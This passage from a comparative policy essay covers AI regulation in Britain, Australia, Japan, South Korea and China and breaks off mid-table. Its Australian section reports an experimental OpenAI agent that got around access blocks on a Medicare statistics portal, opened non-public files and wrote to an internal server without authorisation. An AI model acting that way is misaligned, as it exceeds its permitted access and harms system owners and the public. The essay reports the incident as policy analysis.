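Ministers' best argument is that a good deal of hard law already applies to AI in Britain. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that an organisation has the same legal responsibilities whether it uses AI or an older statistical method (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Data protection law applies to any system that processes personal information. The Equality Act 2010 covers employers and businesses that serve the public. Public bodies must also comply with the Human Rights Act and consider how their decisions affect equality.

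The earlier hiring example supports him. Illinois passed a law to make employers answerable for the discriminatory effects of AI. British employers were already answerable for them under the Equality Act, which prohibits practices that put a protected group at a disadvantage unless the employer can justify them. Like the Illinois duty, the Act applies whatever software the employer uses.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts, made a similar argument about compensation in July 2026. It concluded that contract, negligence, product liability and other established rules can largely deal with harm from AI, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) reports that a business can't escape responsibility for false information just because a chatbot produced it. The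 taskforce's statement is not legally binding, so a judge could disagree with it (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). It also covers only private law in England and Wales, so it can help a victim work out whom to sue but does not set out how regulators should prevent the harm.

Existing law also has gaps. Narayan told the human rights committee that some AI chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act and that the government had sought powers to bring them in. He offered this as proof that ministers act when they find a problem. But nobody seems to have looked for such problems systematically, so although ministers can show that existing law covers a lot of AI, they can't show that it covers enough. A House of Commons committee asked for an analysis of gaps in AI regulation in 2023, and the government agreed to do one. In *Governance of AI* (2024), MPs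 urged the next government to prioritise finishing it. Almost two years later, Narayan said he had not seen a single analysis covering AI as a whole, and he could not say whether regulators outside his department had done their own.

### The bill that never came

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's planned legislation, Labour said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, quotes the promise and notes that no bill had appeared more than two years later. Such a bill would probably have left hiring software to existing law. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness to the human rights inquiry in autumn 2025 said the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

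Ministers put more effort into regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision while regulators relax particular rules. The planned AI Growth Lab would run such sandboxes across the economy. Narayan argued that fixed rules may be a poor fit for AI and that regulation should adapt as the technology does. The government asked the public which rules the lab should never relax, and Narayan named human rights, workers' rights and intellectual property as his own priorities. The lab's design was still unfinished in February 2026.

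A sandbox could supply some of the practical evidence that supporters of soft law want governments to collect before they legislate. But it is better suited to finding rules that are too strict than rules that are missing, because relaxing a rule for a trial reveals little about people whom no rule protects.

Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that serious incidents at AI companies in the summer of 2026 increased the pressure for legislation, but that in October ministers were still struggling to agree how far any rules should go. That month the government proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

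The prime minister, Andy Burnham, acknowledged on 30 November that the cyber bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants common international principles before any AI bill. He hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree on them in November 2027.

A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British law on frontier AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that he said Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed such a law. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Officials fear that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator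 is created. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

Reynolds's fear is plausible, since Britain is a much smaller market than the EU or the United States, and the institute could not easily replace its early access. But the same developers have had binding duties in the EU since August 2025 and still sell their models there. His argument also shows how much the institute depends on the companies it tests, some of which were slow to give it the early access they had promised. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety by Byrne's committee, lists the lack of legal powers to obtain access as one of ten gaps.

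### What the human rights committee found

The Joint Committee on Human Rights has six members from each house of Parliament. It received more than 70 written submissions, held ten evidence sessions and published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September. The committee found problems at every stage of an AI system's life.

British law applies mainly when someone uses an AI system, so most duties fall on the bank or employer using it and few on the developer. Three regulators told the committee that none of them could approve or reject a new AI product before deployment. Narayan agreed that regulators mostly check compliance after release, but argued that the AI Security Institute makes up for this by testing models earlier. The institute works mainly with the developers of large models, so its tests would probably not cover a specialised tool for screening customers or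 job applicants.

Once an AI system is deployed, people often do not know that it is affecting them, and even the organisation using it may be unable to explain a result. The committee heard about systems that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected ethnic minorities, and others that flagged workers for discipline without reasonable cause. One member raised an algorithm that had produced discriminatory results when the Department for Work and Pensions used it to look for benefit fraud. He said the government noticed only because campaign groups challenged it. The department was already subject to the equality duties on which ministers rely, but these did not prevent the problem.

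After an AI system is deployed, it may be unclear who is liable, and the committee found that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. These customers often have fewer resources and are less able to identify the risks. An AI system can also repeat one mistake across very many decisions before a regulator intervenes. Narayan shared part of this concern, and said the government had set up a fund to improve regulators' AI skills.

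### One refusal and the routes to a remedy

Suppose a bank's software refuses a woman a current account because it has confused her with someone suspected of fraud. Data protection law gives her the quickest remedy. If software alone made the decision, the bank must tell her so and let her contest it and ask for a person to reconsider it. She can also request the personal data the bank holds about her, although the bank may withhold some of it to protect its fraud checks. If the reviewer notices the mistake, the woman could have her account within days, at no cost.

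These safeguards became more important when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave organisations more freedom to automate decisions. They apply only when no human was meaningfully involved, so the bank might argue that they do not apply because an employee confirmed the refusal. In its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee calls for clearer law and says that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" is not meaningful involvement. When a member asked how anyone monitors the safeguards, Narayan did not know and offered to write to the committee.

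If the bank will not change its mind, the woman can complain to the data protection regulator, which can fine the bank and order it to correct her data but cannot award her compensation. She can also go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free and can order the bank to compensate her. She has this good remedy because a bank refused her, whereas a job applicant rejected by software has no equivalent ombudsman. Holmes's *AI Regulation Report* (2025) describes one such applicant, a recent graduate who suspects that automated shortlisting is discriminating against her and does not know how to appeal.

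Going to court would be much harder. The Human Rights Act generally doesn't apply to a private bank, and the woman can't sue for breach of contract because she has no contract with the bank. The Equality Act helps only if the error is connected to a protected characteristic such as her ethnicity. For example, the software might confuse names from some communities more often than others. To show this, she would need to know how the software treated other applicants, and the bank holds that information.

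*Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* proposes reversing the burden of proof for algorithmic discrimination, so that the organisation would have to show it had not discriminated. Equality law already shifts the burden to the defendant once a claimant has produced enough evidence to suggest discrimination, but that evidence is often hard to obtain. Neither rule would help a claimant if the software had made a random mistake.

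In a negligence claim, the woman would have to prove that someone was careless and that the carelessness caused her loss. Courts usually ask whether the loss would have happened "but for" the defendant's mistake. The bank may blame the software vendor, and the vendor may blame a fraud database or the developer of the underlying model. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the taskforce sees no reason why courts could not use more flexible tests for AI, including one for cases where several wrongdoers contributed to the same harm. But it thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harms they could not foresee. She would have to pay lawyers to argue these points in a dispute over a bank account.

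### An AI bill and a single regulator

The committee made 20 recommendations, centred on an AI bill. Like the EU's act, the bill would impose heavier duties on riskier systems. It would ban some uses, such as subliminal techniques and software that infers people's emotions. Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need prior approval, and every company in the supply chain would have to take steps to prevent unacceptable harm. Rijo reports that the committee would also ban very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to evade human control.

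The committee would keep part of the 2023 model by putting broad principles in the statute and leaving the detail to codes of practice, which are quicker to update. A single independent regulator would oversee the system, receive complaints and be able to punish companies. The woman refused an account would then have a clear place to complain, and the bank would have to tell her that it had used AI. She would still have to prove her loss to get compensation from a court.

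Prior approval is the most ambitious proposal and could be the most expensive. Under the EU's act, most vendors of high-risk systems will check their own compliance, whereas a British regulator would need enough experts to examine each system before its release. Regulators told the committee that a lack of resources was already a serious obstacle. A new regulator would also have to share cases with existing ones, since the Financial Conduct Authority would still supervise the bank. Harper's objection to a single regulator therefore has some merit, but it does not address the committee's complaint that nobody coordinates the existing regulators.

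The committee measured British law partly against the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, drew it up. The treaty requires countries to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public bodies use AI, to address risks from private companies, and to provide remedies for people harmed. Britain signed it in 2024 but has not ratified it. Narayan saw no significant obstacle to ratification, though he said it was still undecided how far Britain would extend the treaty's obligations to private companies. Ratification alone would not give the bank's rejected customer a new claim, because British courts do not enforce a treaty for individuals until Parliament puts it into domestic law.

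The government responded to the committee on 20 November 2026, six days after its two-month deadline. According to Business Quarter, it emphasised the continuing role of existing specialist regulators, and it has set no timetable for an AI bill. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan had promised to legislate "wherever necessary". He also recalled that Britain's early laws against child labour in factories achieved little until the government appointed four inspectors in 1833. He is right that laws need capable institutions, as New York City's hiring law has also shown. But the factory inspectors had a statute to enforce, whereas the AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical experts, has no legal power to make a developer cooperate.

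## Australia's moves between voluntary and mandatory rules

Australia, like Britain, has no general AI law and mostly relies on older statutes, but it has changed course more often. A conservative government published voluntary ethics principles in 2019. The Labor government that replaced it in 2022 proposed binding rules for high-risk uses of AI in 2024 and set them aside in December 2025. On 10 November 2026 it announced binding duties for developers of the most powerful models, but these duties still need legislation.

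### Eight principles and what firms did with them

The AI Ethics Principles of November 2019 cover human, societal and environmental wellbeing; human-centred values; fairness; privacy and security; reliability and safety; transparency and explainability; contestability; and accountability. The government called them aspirational and said they complemented existing law. Its stated aim was to build public trust in AI and help businesses use it well. A few large companies, including Commonwealth Bank, Telstra and Microsoft, agreed to try them out.

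Nobody had to report whether they followed the principles, so the best evidence comes from a survey five years later. For the Responsible AI Index 2024, the government's National AI Centre had the research firm Fifth Quadrant question 413 executives responsible for AI in their organisations. Of these, 78% believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but this was correct in only 29% of cases. On average, organisations had adopted 12 of the 38 practices the researchers listed, in areas such as fairness, transparency and oversight.

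This gap probably arose because many executives sincerely thought they complied, which is easy to think when a principle comes with no test. Ethics washing explains it less well, since executives had little to gain by misleading a research firm. The survey relied on executives' own accounts of their practices and did not measure whether firms with more of these practices harmed fewer people. It also can't show whether the same firms would have done more under a law. In New York City, few employers published a bias audit even after the city required one.

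### The guardrails proposed in 2024

By January 2024, after a public consultation, the Labor government had concluded that voluntary commitments were not enough for high-risk uses, and that existing law did too little to prevent harm before it happened. In September the industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed ten mandatory guardrails. Organisations would have to:

- take responsibility for compliance;
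- manage risks;
- govern their data;
- test and monitor systems;
- keep a human in control;
- tell people when AI affects them;
- let people challenge the results;
- share information along the supply chain;
- keep records;
- show through an assessment that they met the other requirements.

The guardrails would have bound both developers and deployers. The government favoured defining high risk by how badly a use could affect people's rights, safety, health or legal position. It also proposed covering advanced general-purpose models, because nobody can foresee all their uses. It left open whether to amend existing laws one by one or pass a single AI act.

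On the same day, the government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard whose first nine guardrails matched the proposed mandatory ones. Firms could therefore use the voluntary standard to practise for the binding rules, much as supporters of soft law recommend, but those rules never took effect.

### Why the National AI Plan set them aside

Husic left the ministry after the May 2025 election. That August the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing the guardrails until reviews had established where existing law fell short. It thought AI could add more than A$100 billion to the economy over a decade and worried that poorly designed regulation would limit this gain.

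The National AI Plan of December 2025 went further by making existing law the foundation of Australia's approach. In *Keep Australians safe*, the part of the plan on risk, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources gives several reasons. Australian law is largely technology-neutral, so it already applies to AI, and existing regulators know their own sectors. A Treasury review had found that consumers have the same protections for AI products as for other products. The department also wanted to give businesses the confidence to adopt AI, and noted that many were unsure about their liability.

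Voluntary guidance would cover much of the rest. The National AI Centre had reduced its advice to six "essential practices", and a new AI Safety Institute would test models and advise regulators. Computer Weekly's *Australia launches Office of AI to drive world-first national framework* puts the institute's funding at about A$30 million. According to the plan, the government would "not hesitate to intervene" if bad actors or broader harms made more regulation necessary.

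Looking for gaps in existing law before passing a new one is sensible, and Australia did more of this than Britain, with separate reviews of consumer law, health care and medical software. Under the plan, regulators were to report any gaps to the institute, but they could report only what they knew about, and AI developers had no general duty to tell them when something went wrong with a model.

The government began to move back towards binding rules seven months later. On 15 July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced national AI standards and a new Office of AI to design them. He said that Australia had been responding issue by issue and sector by sector, and argued that clear rules would attract investors, an argument the plan had made for voluntary guidance. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the speech as a significant shift, although the firmest requirements in the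 speech concerned data centres' use of energy and water, and safety rules for frontier models came later.

### The Medicare portal incident

On 18 June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. It got around access blocks on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal run by the agency Services Australia. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI used the model for internal training and evaluation, without all the safeguards of its public products. The company said it had not authorised these actions and had found no evidence that the agent reached medical records.

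OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the incident. It wrote to a generic email address that staff checked only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Services Australia then took five days to alert the national cyber security centre. Albanese disclosed the incident on 24 September. He said he believed no personal information had been exposed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

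That day he ordered a rapid review, led by his own department, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The department's *Terms of Reference* asked officials to examine reporting duties, information-sharing between agencies, cooperation by AI firms, the security of government systems, and whether existing offences and penalties were adequate.

The review produced 18 recommendations. The government published them on 10 November and accepted them all, but it has not released the full report. Among other things, they called on the government or its agencies to:

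- consider mandatory reporting, within a set time, of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving AI agents;
- consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, and a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models;
- train staff, strengthen basic cyber defences and connect fewer government systems to the internet;
- work out what capacity the AI Safety Institute needs for research and evaluation;
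- examine how AI could affect the hazards in national crisis plans, and report by the end of 2026.

Ministers commit to very little by accepting a recommendation to "consider" a law. They have promised to look at options for criminal law but have not chosen one. But they went further than the review on reporting by announcing a mandatory duty the same day.

### Six duties, with much still to settle

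The government plans to create an AI safety regulator by statute and give it six duties to enforce. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists them. Frontier AI companies that operate in Australia would have to:

1. maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
2. identify and manage serious risks from their models;
3. notify the government rapidly of incidents;
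4. allow independent assessment of their models;
5. publish and maintain safety and security frameworks;
6. adapt as standards change with the technology.

These resemble the promises that six companies made at the White House in September, except that a regulator could impose "significant penalties" for breaking them. The notification duty may also be broader than those in American states. According to an Associated Press report in The New Indian Express, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), it would extend to misaligned behaviour that conflicts with a developer's intentions. The Medicare incident would qualify even though nobody was hurt.

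The EU and California already impose binding duties on the same developers, so Albanese exaggerated when he called Australia a "first mover". Australia does not yet have a bill, and EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government has set no date for introducing one, although Baker McKenzie expected legislation for the wider AI standards early in 2027.

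The government has also left out much of the detail that would determine how strict these rules are. It has not said how large the penalties would be or how many hours "rapidly" allows. It describes frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge but sets no threshold for computing power or revenue, so a company near the boundary cannot tell whether it is covered. It has not said how serious an incident must be to require a report. Models often do small things their developers did not intend, and a regulator that received a report of each could miss the important ones.

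Officials have said that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments. In Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the head of the Australian Computer Society, Prins Ralson, asks where the skilled people for this work will come from. The question is fair, because the institute started with A$30 million and will have to test models from several of the world's richest companies. In October, Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence suggested another arrangement, in which independent experts placed inside the leading companies would report safety findings and incidents (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)).

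A harder problem is that Australia may not have enough power over American developers to make them comply with the duties. Britain's business secretary feared that his country would lose access to the best models if it passed a national law. Australian ministers are counting on companies wanting to build data centres in Australia enough to accept conditions. The joint committee recommended that security agencies get early access to new models before a company may train them in Australia.

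Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, thinks the regulator will be effective only if Australia becomes part of the supply chain for frontier AI, for instance by hosting model training. She sees copyright licensing as the main barrier to that. The government has refused to let AI companies train on Australian work without permission, so protecting artists may reduce its influence over AI safety. Australia would still have some leverage, since a company that ignored the regulator could lose customers there.

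OpenAI has not resisted so far. It apologised for the incident and its slow response, and said it had added monitoring so that staff can stop training if a model uses the internet improperly. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the joint committee that OpenAI would support mandatory incident reporting. No legislation had been drafted at that point, and companies' support for a principle has not reliably predicted how they react to specific legal wording.

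### Who would stay under soft rules

The 2024 and 2026 proposals would make different organisations answerable for different harms:

| | Guardrails proposed in 2024 | Duties announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, and developers of advanced general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Main concern | Harm to people from how an organisation uses AI | Security and serious risks from the models themselves |
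| Outside scrutiny | Assessment of compliance, not always by an outsider | Independent assessment of models |
| People affected by a decision | Told about the AI and able to challenge the result | Not covered by the six duties |
| Status in early December 2026 | Set aside | No bill yet |

The 2024 guardrails would probably have required an employer whose software ranks job applicants to test the software, keep a person in control, tell applicants about it and let them challenge a rejection. The 2026 duties do not apply to that employer, and they apply to its software vendor only if the vendor also develops a frontier model. Both are still subject to Australian anti-discrimination law, but the six essential practices are voluntary. Most firms in the 2024 survey wrongly thought they were following voluntary advice of this kind.

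Other measures might fill some of the gap. In July 2026 the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* set out five areas for action but promised legislation in only one, a "digital duty of care" requiring AI companies to build safety into their products. Ministers are consulting on privacy, will "examine options" on consumer law, and will pursue workplace safety through a forum with employers and unions. The fifth priority is a framework for automated decisions, which would cover federal agencies but not private employers or banks.

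The ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decision-making, called the July standards a good starting point but wanted more on harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and unsafe health apps. The frontier duties announced since mostly address different risks. The joint committee's final report in November contained more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Ministers could draw on these if they want to widen the law.

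### Law made after an incident

The Australian plan gives some support to the objection that lawmakers who act after a shock tend to write rules that fit that shock. The rapid review's terms limited it to cyber incidents involving AI, and the resulting duties concentrate on security, notification and the most advanced models. The use of "frontier" to decide which companies are covered is especially open to this objection. A model at the frontier in 2026 will not stay there for long, but an agent running on it could still break into a portal in 2028, when its developer may no longer be covered.

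Dramatic events also attract attention. Biased hiring software harms people one rejection at a time, so no single event forces a prime minister to respond publicly. Australia's Robodebt scheme did much more harm than the Medicare incident. From the mid-2010s until 2019, the government used a crude automated calculation, not AI, to unlawfully demand welfare repayments from more than 400,000 people. A royal commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in 2023, and ministers were still promising to develop one in July 2026, yet they took less than two months to announce duties for frontier developers. Governments probably find it easier to regulate a foreign company than their own departments.

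Australia had begun its return to binding rules before the incident. Albanese announced mandatory standards in July, two months before OpenAI told him about the portal. The incident seems to have changed the content of those standards by adding frontier safety to a plan about data centres and copyright. Some of the additions, such as independent assessment and risk management, could also catch dangers that have nothing to do with hacking. Albanese described the incident's direct implications as minor, so legislators have a chance to act before a more damaging failure.

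The best reply to the objection is that the government could not enforce the principles. OpenAI's handling of the incident fits badly with the 2019 principles of reliability and accountability, but no official could have penalised the company for breaching them. Albanese could only complain to its chief executive, Sam Altman. The 2025 plan relied on existing law, but it remains uncertain whether the intrusion broke any Australian law. Computer offences generally require that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, which is hard to show when a model acts against its developer's instructions. The cyber security minister, Tony Burke, wants to rule out the defence that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

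The incident also shows a weakness in waiting for evidence before legislating. The government learned of the gap in its law only because OpenAI chose to report the incident, and only after 12 weeks. A narrow duty to report incidents would have suited the cautious approach of 2025, because it would have supplied the evidence that approach depended on without telling developers how to build anything. Such a duty also needs someone competent to receive the reports. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an account drawn from emails and texts, describes delays in Canberra as well.

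The reply is a reason to impose duties on developers like OpenAI, but not to exempt ordinary deployers, because the 2019 principles couldn't be enforced against them either. The government drafted rules for deployers in 2024 without waiting for a disaster. It dropped them 15 months later, when no recent incident made that politically risky.

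## Three Asian approaches: Japan, South Korea and China

Japan, South Korea and China regulate AI with different degrees of legal force. Japan passed an AI statute in 2025 that contains no penalties. South Korea's statute, in force since January 2026, sets duties and small fines, though the government is generally not imposing the fines yet. China has no general AI law, but since 2022 its regulators have issued binding rules for one use of AI after another, and they can take a service offline. China's chatbot rules took effect less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which makes them an important test of the claim that law is always too slow.

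### How Japan expects firms to comply

Japan's AI Promotion Act passed in May 2025 and came fully into force on 1 September, according to Clifford Chance (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* traces the Act to a philosophy the government calls "agile governance", which holds that rigid rules written in advance soon become obsolete and may hinder innovation. Japan responded to this pacing problem by putting its soft approach into a statute.

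Companies that use AI in their business must "strive" to become more efficient with it and must cooperate with government measures. Hogan Lovells' *APAC AI Monitor* (2025) describes these responsibilities as non-binding. What the Act adds to a set of principles is a government that has the job of looking into problems. Suppose a Tokyo employer uses software to rank job applicants, and rejected applicants complain that it is biased. The pressure on the employer could build in four stages:

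1. Official guidelines, which the government approved in December 2025, describe appropriate use. They also address overseas companies.
2. Under Article 16 the government investigates and analyses cases of risk. White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law* adds that the AI Strategic Headquarters, which consists of the prime minister and the whole cabinet, can ask anyone to cooperate.
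3. The government gives the employer guidance or advice.
4. If the employer ignores it, the government may publish the employer's name, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*.

The Act has no fifth stage. Nemko Digital, a compliance business, says Japan relies on data protection, competition, intellectual property and product safety law for binding enforcement. *Japan's emerging framework for responsible AI* (Inoue and Kamata, 2025) describes the Act as one of three non-binding pillars, alongside guidelines for business and interpretive guidance.

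The best argument for this system is that companies can feel strong pressure to comply even without a penalty clause. A large Japanese firm deals with the same ministries for years over licences, subsidies and contracts, so it has a lot to lose by annoying them. A Japanese expert interviewed for *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) said that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of guidance on screening telecommunications suppliers for national security, which named no supplier, though everyone knew the target. The government also sets conditions when it buys AI. Its 2026 procurement guideline requires sellers to complete check sheets, and officials verify a system before release and again after a major update to the model.

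Regular contact also lets officials hear about a problem before it becomes a legal dispute. Australia had no such routine with OpenAI when one of the company's agents got into the Medicare portal, and did not find out for 12 weeks.

But the evidence that guidance means "obey" is one anonymous interview, and Schwab and colleagues did not observe whether companies comply. The telecommunications example also comes from an industry that depends heavily on the state. A foreign chatbot developer with no Japanese licence or government contract has less reason to worry about displeasing a ministry, and a ministry may never contact a small employer. Informal pressure can also be unfair to companies, because a firm that disagrees with the advice has no formal penalty to appeal.

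### South Korea's duties and its 30 million won fine

South Korea took much longer to legislate. OECD (2026) records that legislators first tabled an AI bill in July 2020, and that the National Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act, which it passed on 26 December 2024. Most of the Act promotes the industry, through measures such as research support, data centres and help for start-ups. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reports that its regulatory part applies to only three areas:

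- **Generative AI.** Companies must tell users in advance that a product uses AI and must label what it generates.
- **High-performance AI.** Developers must manage the risks of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The model must also be state of the art and pose a serious risk, so very few qualify.
- **High-impact AI.** This covers uses that can seriously affect people's lives or rights, including hiring, lending and the assessment of pupils.

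A vendor of hiring software must check for itself whether its product is high-impact. According to Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, the vendor can ask the science ministry to confirm its answer. If the product is high-impact, the vendor must publish its plan for reducing risks, its measures to protect users and the contact details of the person in charge. The employer may have little to do, because under the draft enforcement decree, as Min points out in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a company using AI needed no separate measures if the developer had met its own obligations. The EU's act, by contrast, gives the employer duties that the vendor cannot fulfil for it.

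Article 27 of the statute also provides for ethical principles. The government published a new set in August 2026, seven months after the binding duties began. It contains three values, including human dignity, and seven principles, including fairness. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026) reports that the government plans to add examples and checklists for each sector later. Korea is using its principles to guide conduct that the law does not cover, which is closer to the role Luciano Floridi proposed for soft ethics than Europe's earlier use of principles to prepare for a law.

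South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists the breaches that can lead to a fine: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative in Korea, refusing an inspection and disobeying a corrective order. A foreign company needs a representative if, for instance, its worldwide revenue exceeds one trillion won a year. The maximum fine is 0.003% of that amount. The ministry can also order a company to suspend a dangerous service, which could cost the company far more, but the fine for defying that order is also capped at 30 million won.

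Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, illustrates the Act's limits with xAI's Grok, which in January 2026 let users turn ordinary photographs into sexual ones. She writes that the Act would only require a watermark on such an image and impose a fine if it was missing. This may overstate the penalty, because according to Shin & Kim a missing label leads first to a corrective order. A separate law on sexual violence protects victims better, with up to five years in prison for making such images in order to distribute them.

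### The first year of the Korean act

The ministry had planned to publish a draft of the enforcement decree, which supplies the Act's details, by the end of June 2025, but did not do so until 8 September. That December, Startup Alliance surveyed 101 Korean AI start-ups, and 98% said they did not feel ready to comply. They had good reason to feel unprepared, since the Act was due to apply within weeks and the draft decree was only about three months old, though companies that dislike a law also have an interest in saying they are not ready for it.

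By then the government had already promised a grace period. According to Lee, the September draft raised the possibility, and an updated draft published on 12 November set a minimum of one year without fines. The US International Trade Administration says the ministry will also put off investigations during that time, except in exceptional cases. Digital Today reports that a help desk advising companies received 172 inquiries in its first ten days. Of the 94 that came in online, 53 were about the transparency duty and 16 about whether a system was high-impact. The ministry later turned the answers into a casebook and, according to Digital Today's *MSIT publishes casebook for AI Basic Act help desk*, decided to keep the desk permanently.

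Legislators were already revising the Act by the summer. According to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026), amendments that took effect on 21 July mostly promoted AI, for example by giving AI products priority in public purchasing and helping vulnerable groups to use them. Members of the Assembly introduced nine more bills between 22 June and 3 August, according to 안's *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (2026). Some would tighten the Act, including one that would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security and another that would extend the high-impact category from hiring to the software that assigns workers their tasks. Others would loosen it, for example by exempting simple edits such as colour correction from the labelling duty.

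Critics disagree about whether the Act is too strict or too weak. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from an American think tank that favours light regulation of technology, argues that broad definitions and blunt triggers could misdirect oversight and constrain innovation. Min considers the law "largely an empty shell" and expects any serious enforcement to come from the data protection regulator. Korea's human rights commission warned that the unclear decree would leave loopholes. These complaints are compatible, because when a duty is unclear and the fine is tiny, a careful company can end up paying for legal advice while a careless one ignores the duty.

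심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*, reports that in October Amazon's cloud business, AWS, held Korea up as a reference for other countries. The article highlights the Act's first year, which focused on guidance rather than punishment. AWS has an interest in gentle enforcement, and the year offers little evidence about whether the Act changes conduct, since companies had almost no penalty to fear. For most of them, hard law has so far worked like a voluntary code. This will change only if the ministry starts to impose fines after January 2027. Lee recommends larger penalties and a phased timetable instead of a longer grace period.

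### China's filing and labelling rules

China also began with ethics. In June 2019 an expert committee under its science ministry published eight principles for responsible AI, including fairness, privacy and, as in Japan, agile governance. In September 2021 the committee added a longer set of ethical norms for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, started on binding rules before anyone could find out whether the norms worked. When the norms came out, it had already published a draft rule on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products people see.

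Du's doctoral dissertation, *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), counted how often policy documents from 2017 to 2024 mentioned different ways of regulating AI. Binding legislation accounted for 37.9% of the mentions in the Chinese documents, and its use grew by half over the period. The count measures emphasis in official texts, not how strictly anyone enforces them.

The rule on recommendation algorithms introduced a filing duty. It applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", which in practice means those that could spread views or organise people. The company must:

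1. assess its own algorithm and write a report;
2. file the report within ten working days of launching the service, with the type of algorithm and what it is for;
3. wait for a filing number, which the regulator has 30 working days to issue if the documents are complete;
4. display the number on its website or app;
5. report significant changes within ten working days.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI added a security assessment for chatbots open to the public, and in practice a developer needs the regulator's acceptance before launch. A national standards committee specified what to test in February 2024. Reviewers must check the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, so a developer can't pass with a chatbot that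 refuses everything. By the end of 2024, the regulator had accepted 302 generative AI services.

China's rules for labelling AI-generated content became more detailed on 1 September 2025. The developer must add a visible or audible label, such as a line of text or a spoken notice, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. When someone posts the file, the platform must check for the hidden label and, if it finds one, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If the hidden label is missing, the platform must mark the content as possibly AI-generated when the user declares it to be, or as suspected AI-generated when the platform detects signs of AI. Nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

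China's 2022 rule on algorithms sets a maximum fine of 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), even lower than Korea's. Companies comply mainly because the regulator can suspend a service or keep it off the market. A legislature may therefore restrain large firms more effectively by giving a regulator that power than by arguing over the size of the fine.

### How fast governments made the rules

The next table measures the time from the first public draft or bill to the date when the rules took effect.

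| Rule | First draft or bill | In effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | March 2022 | 6 months |
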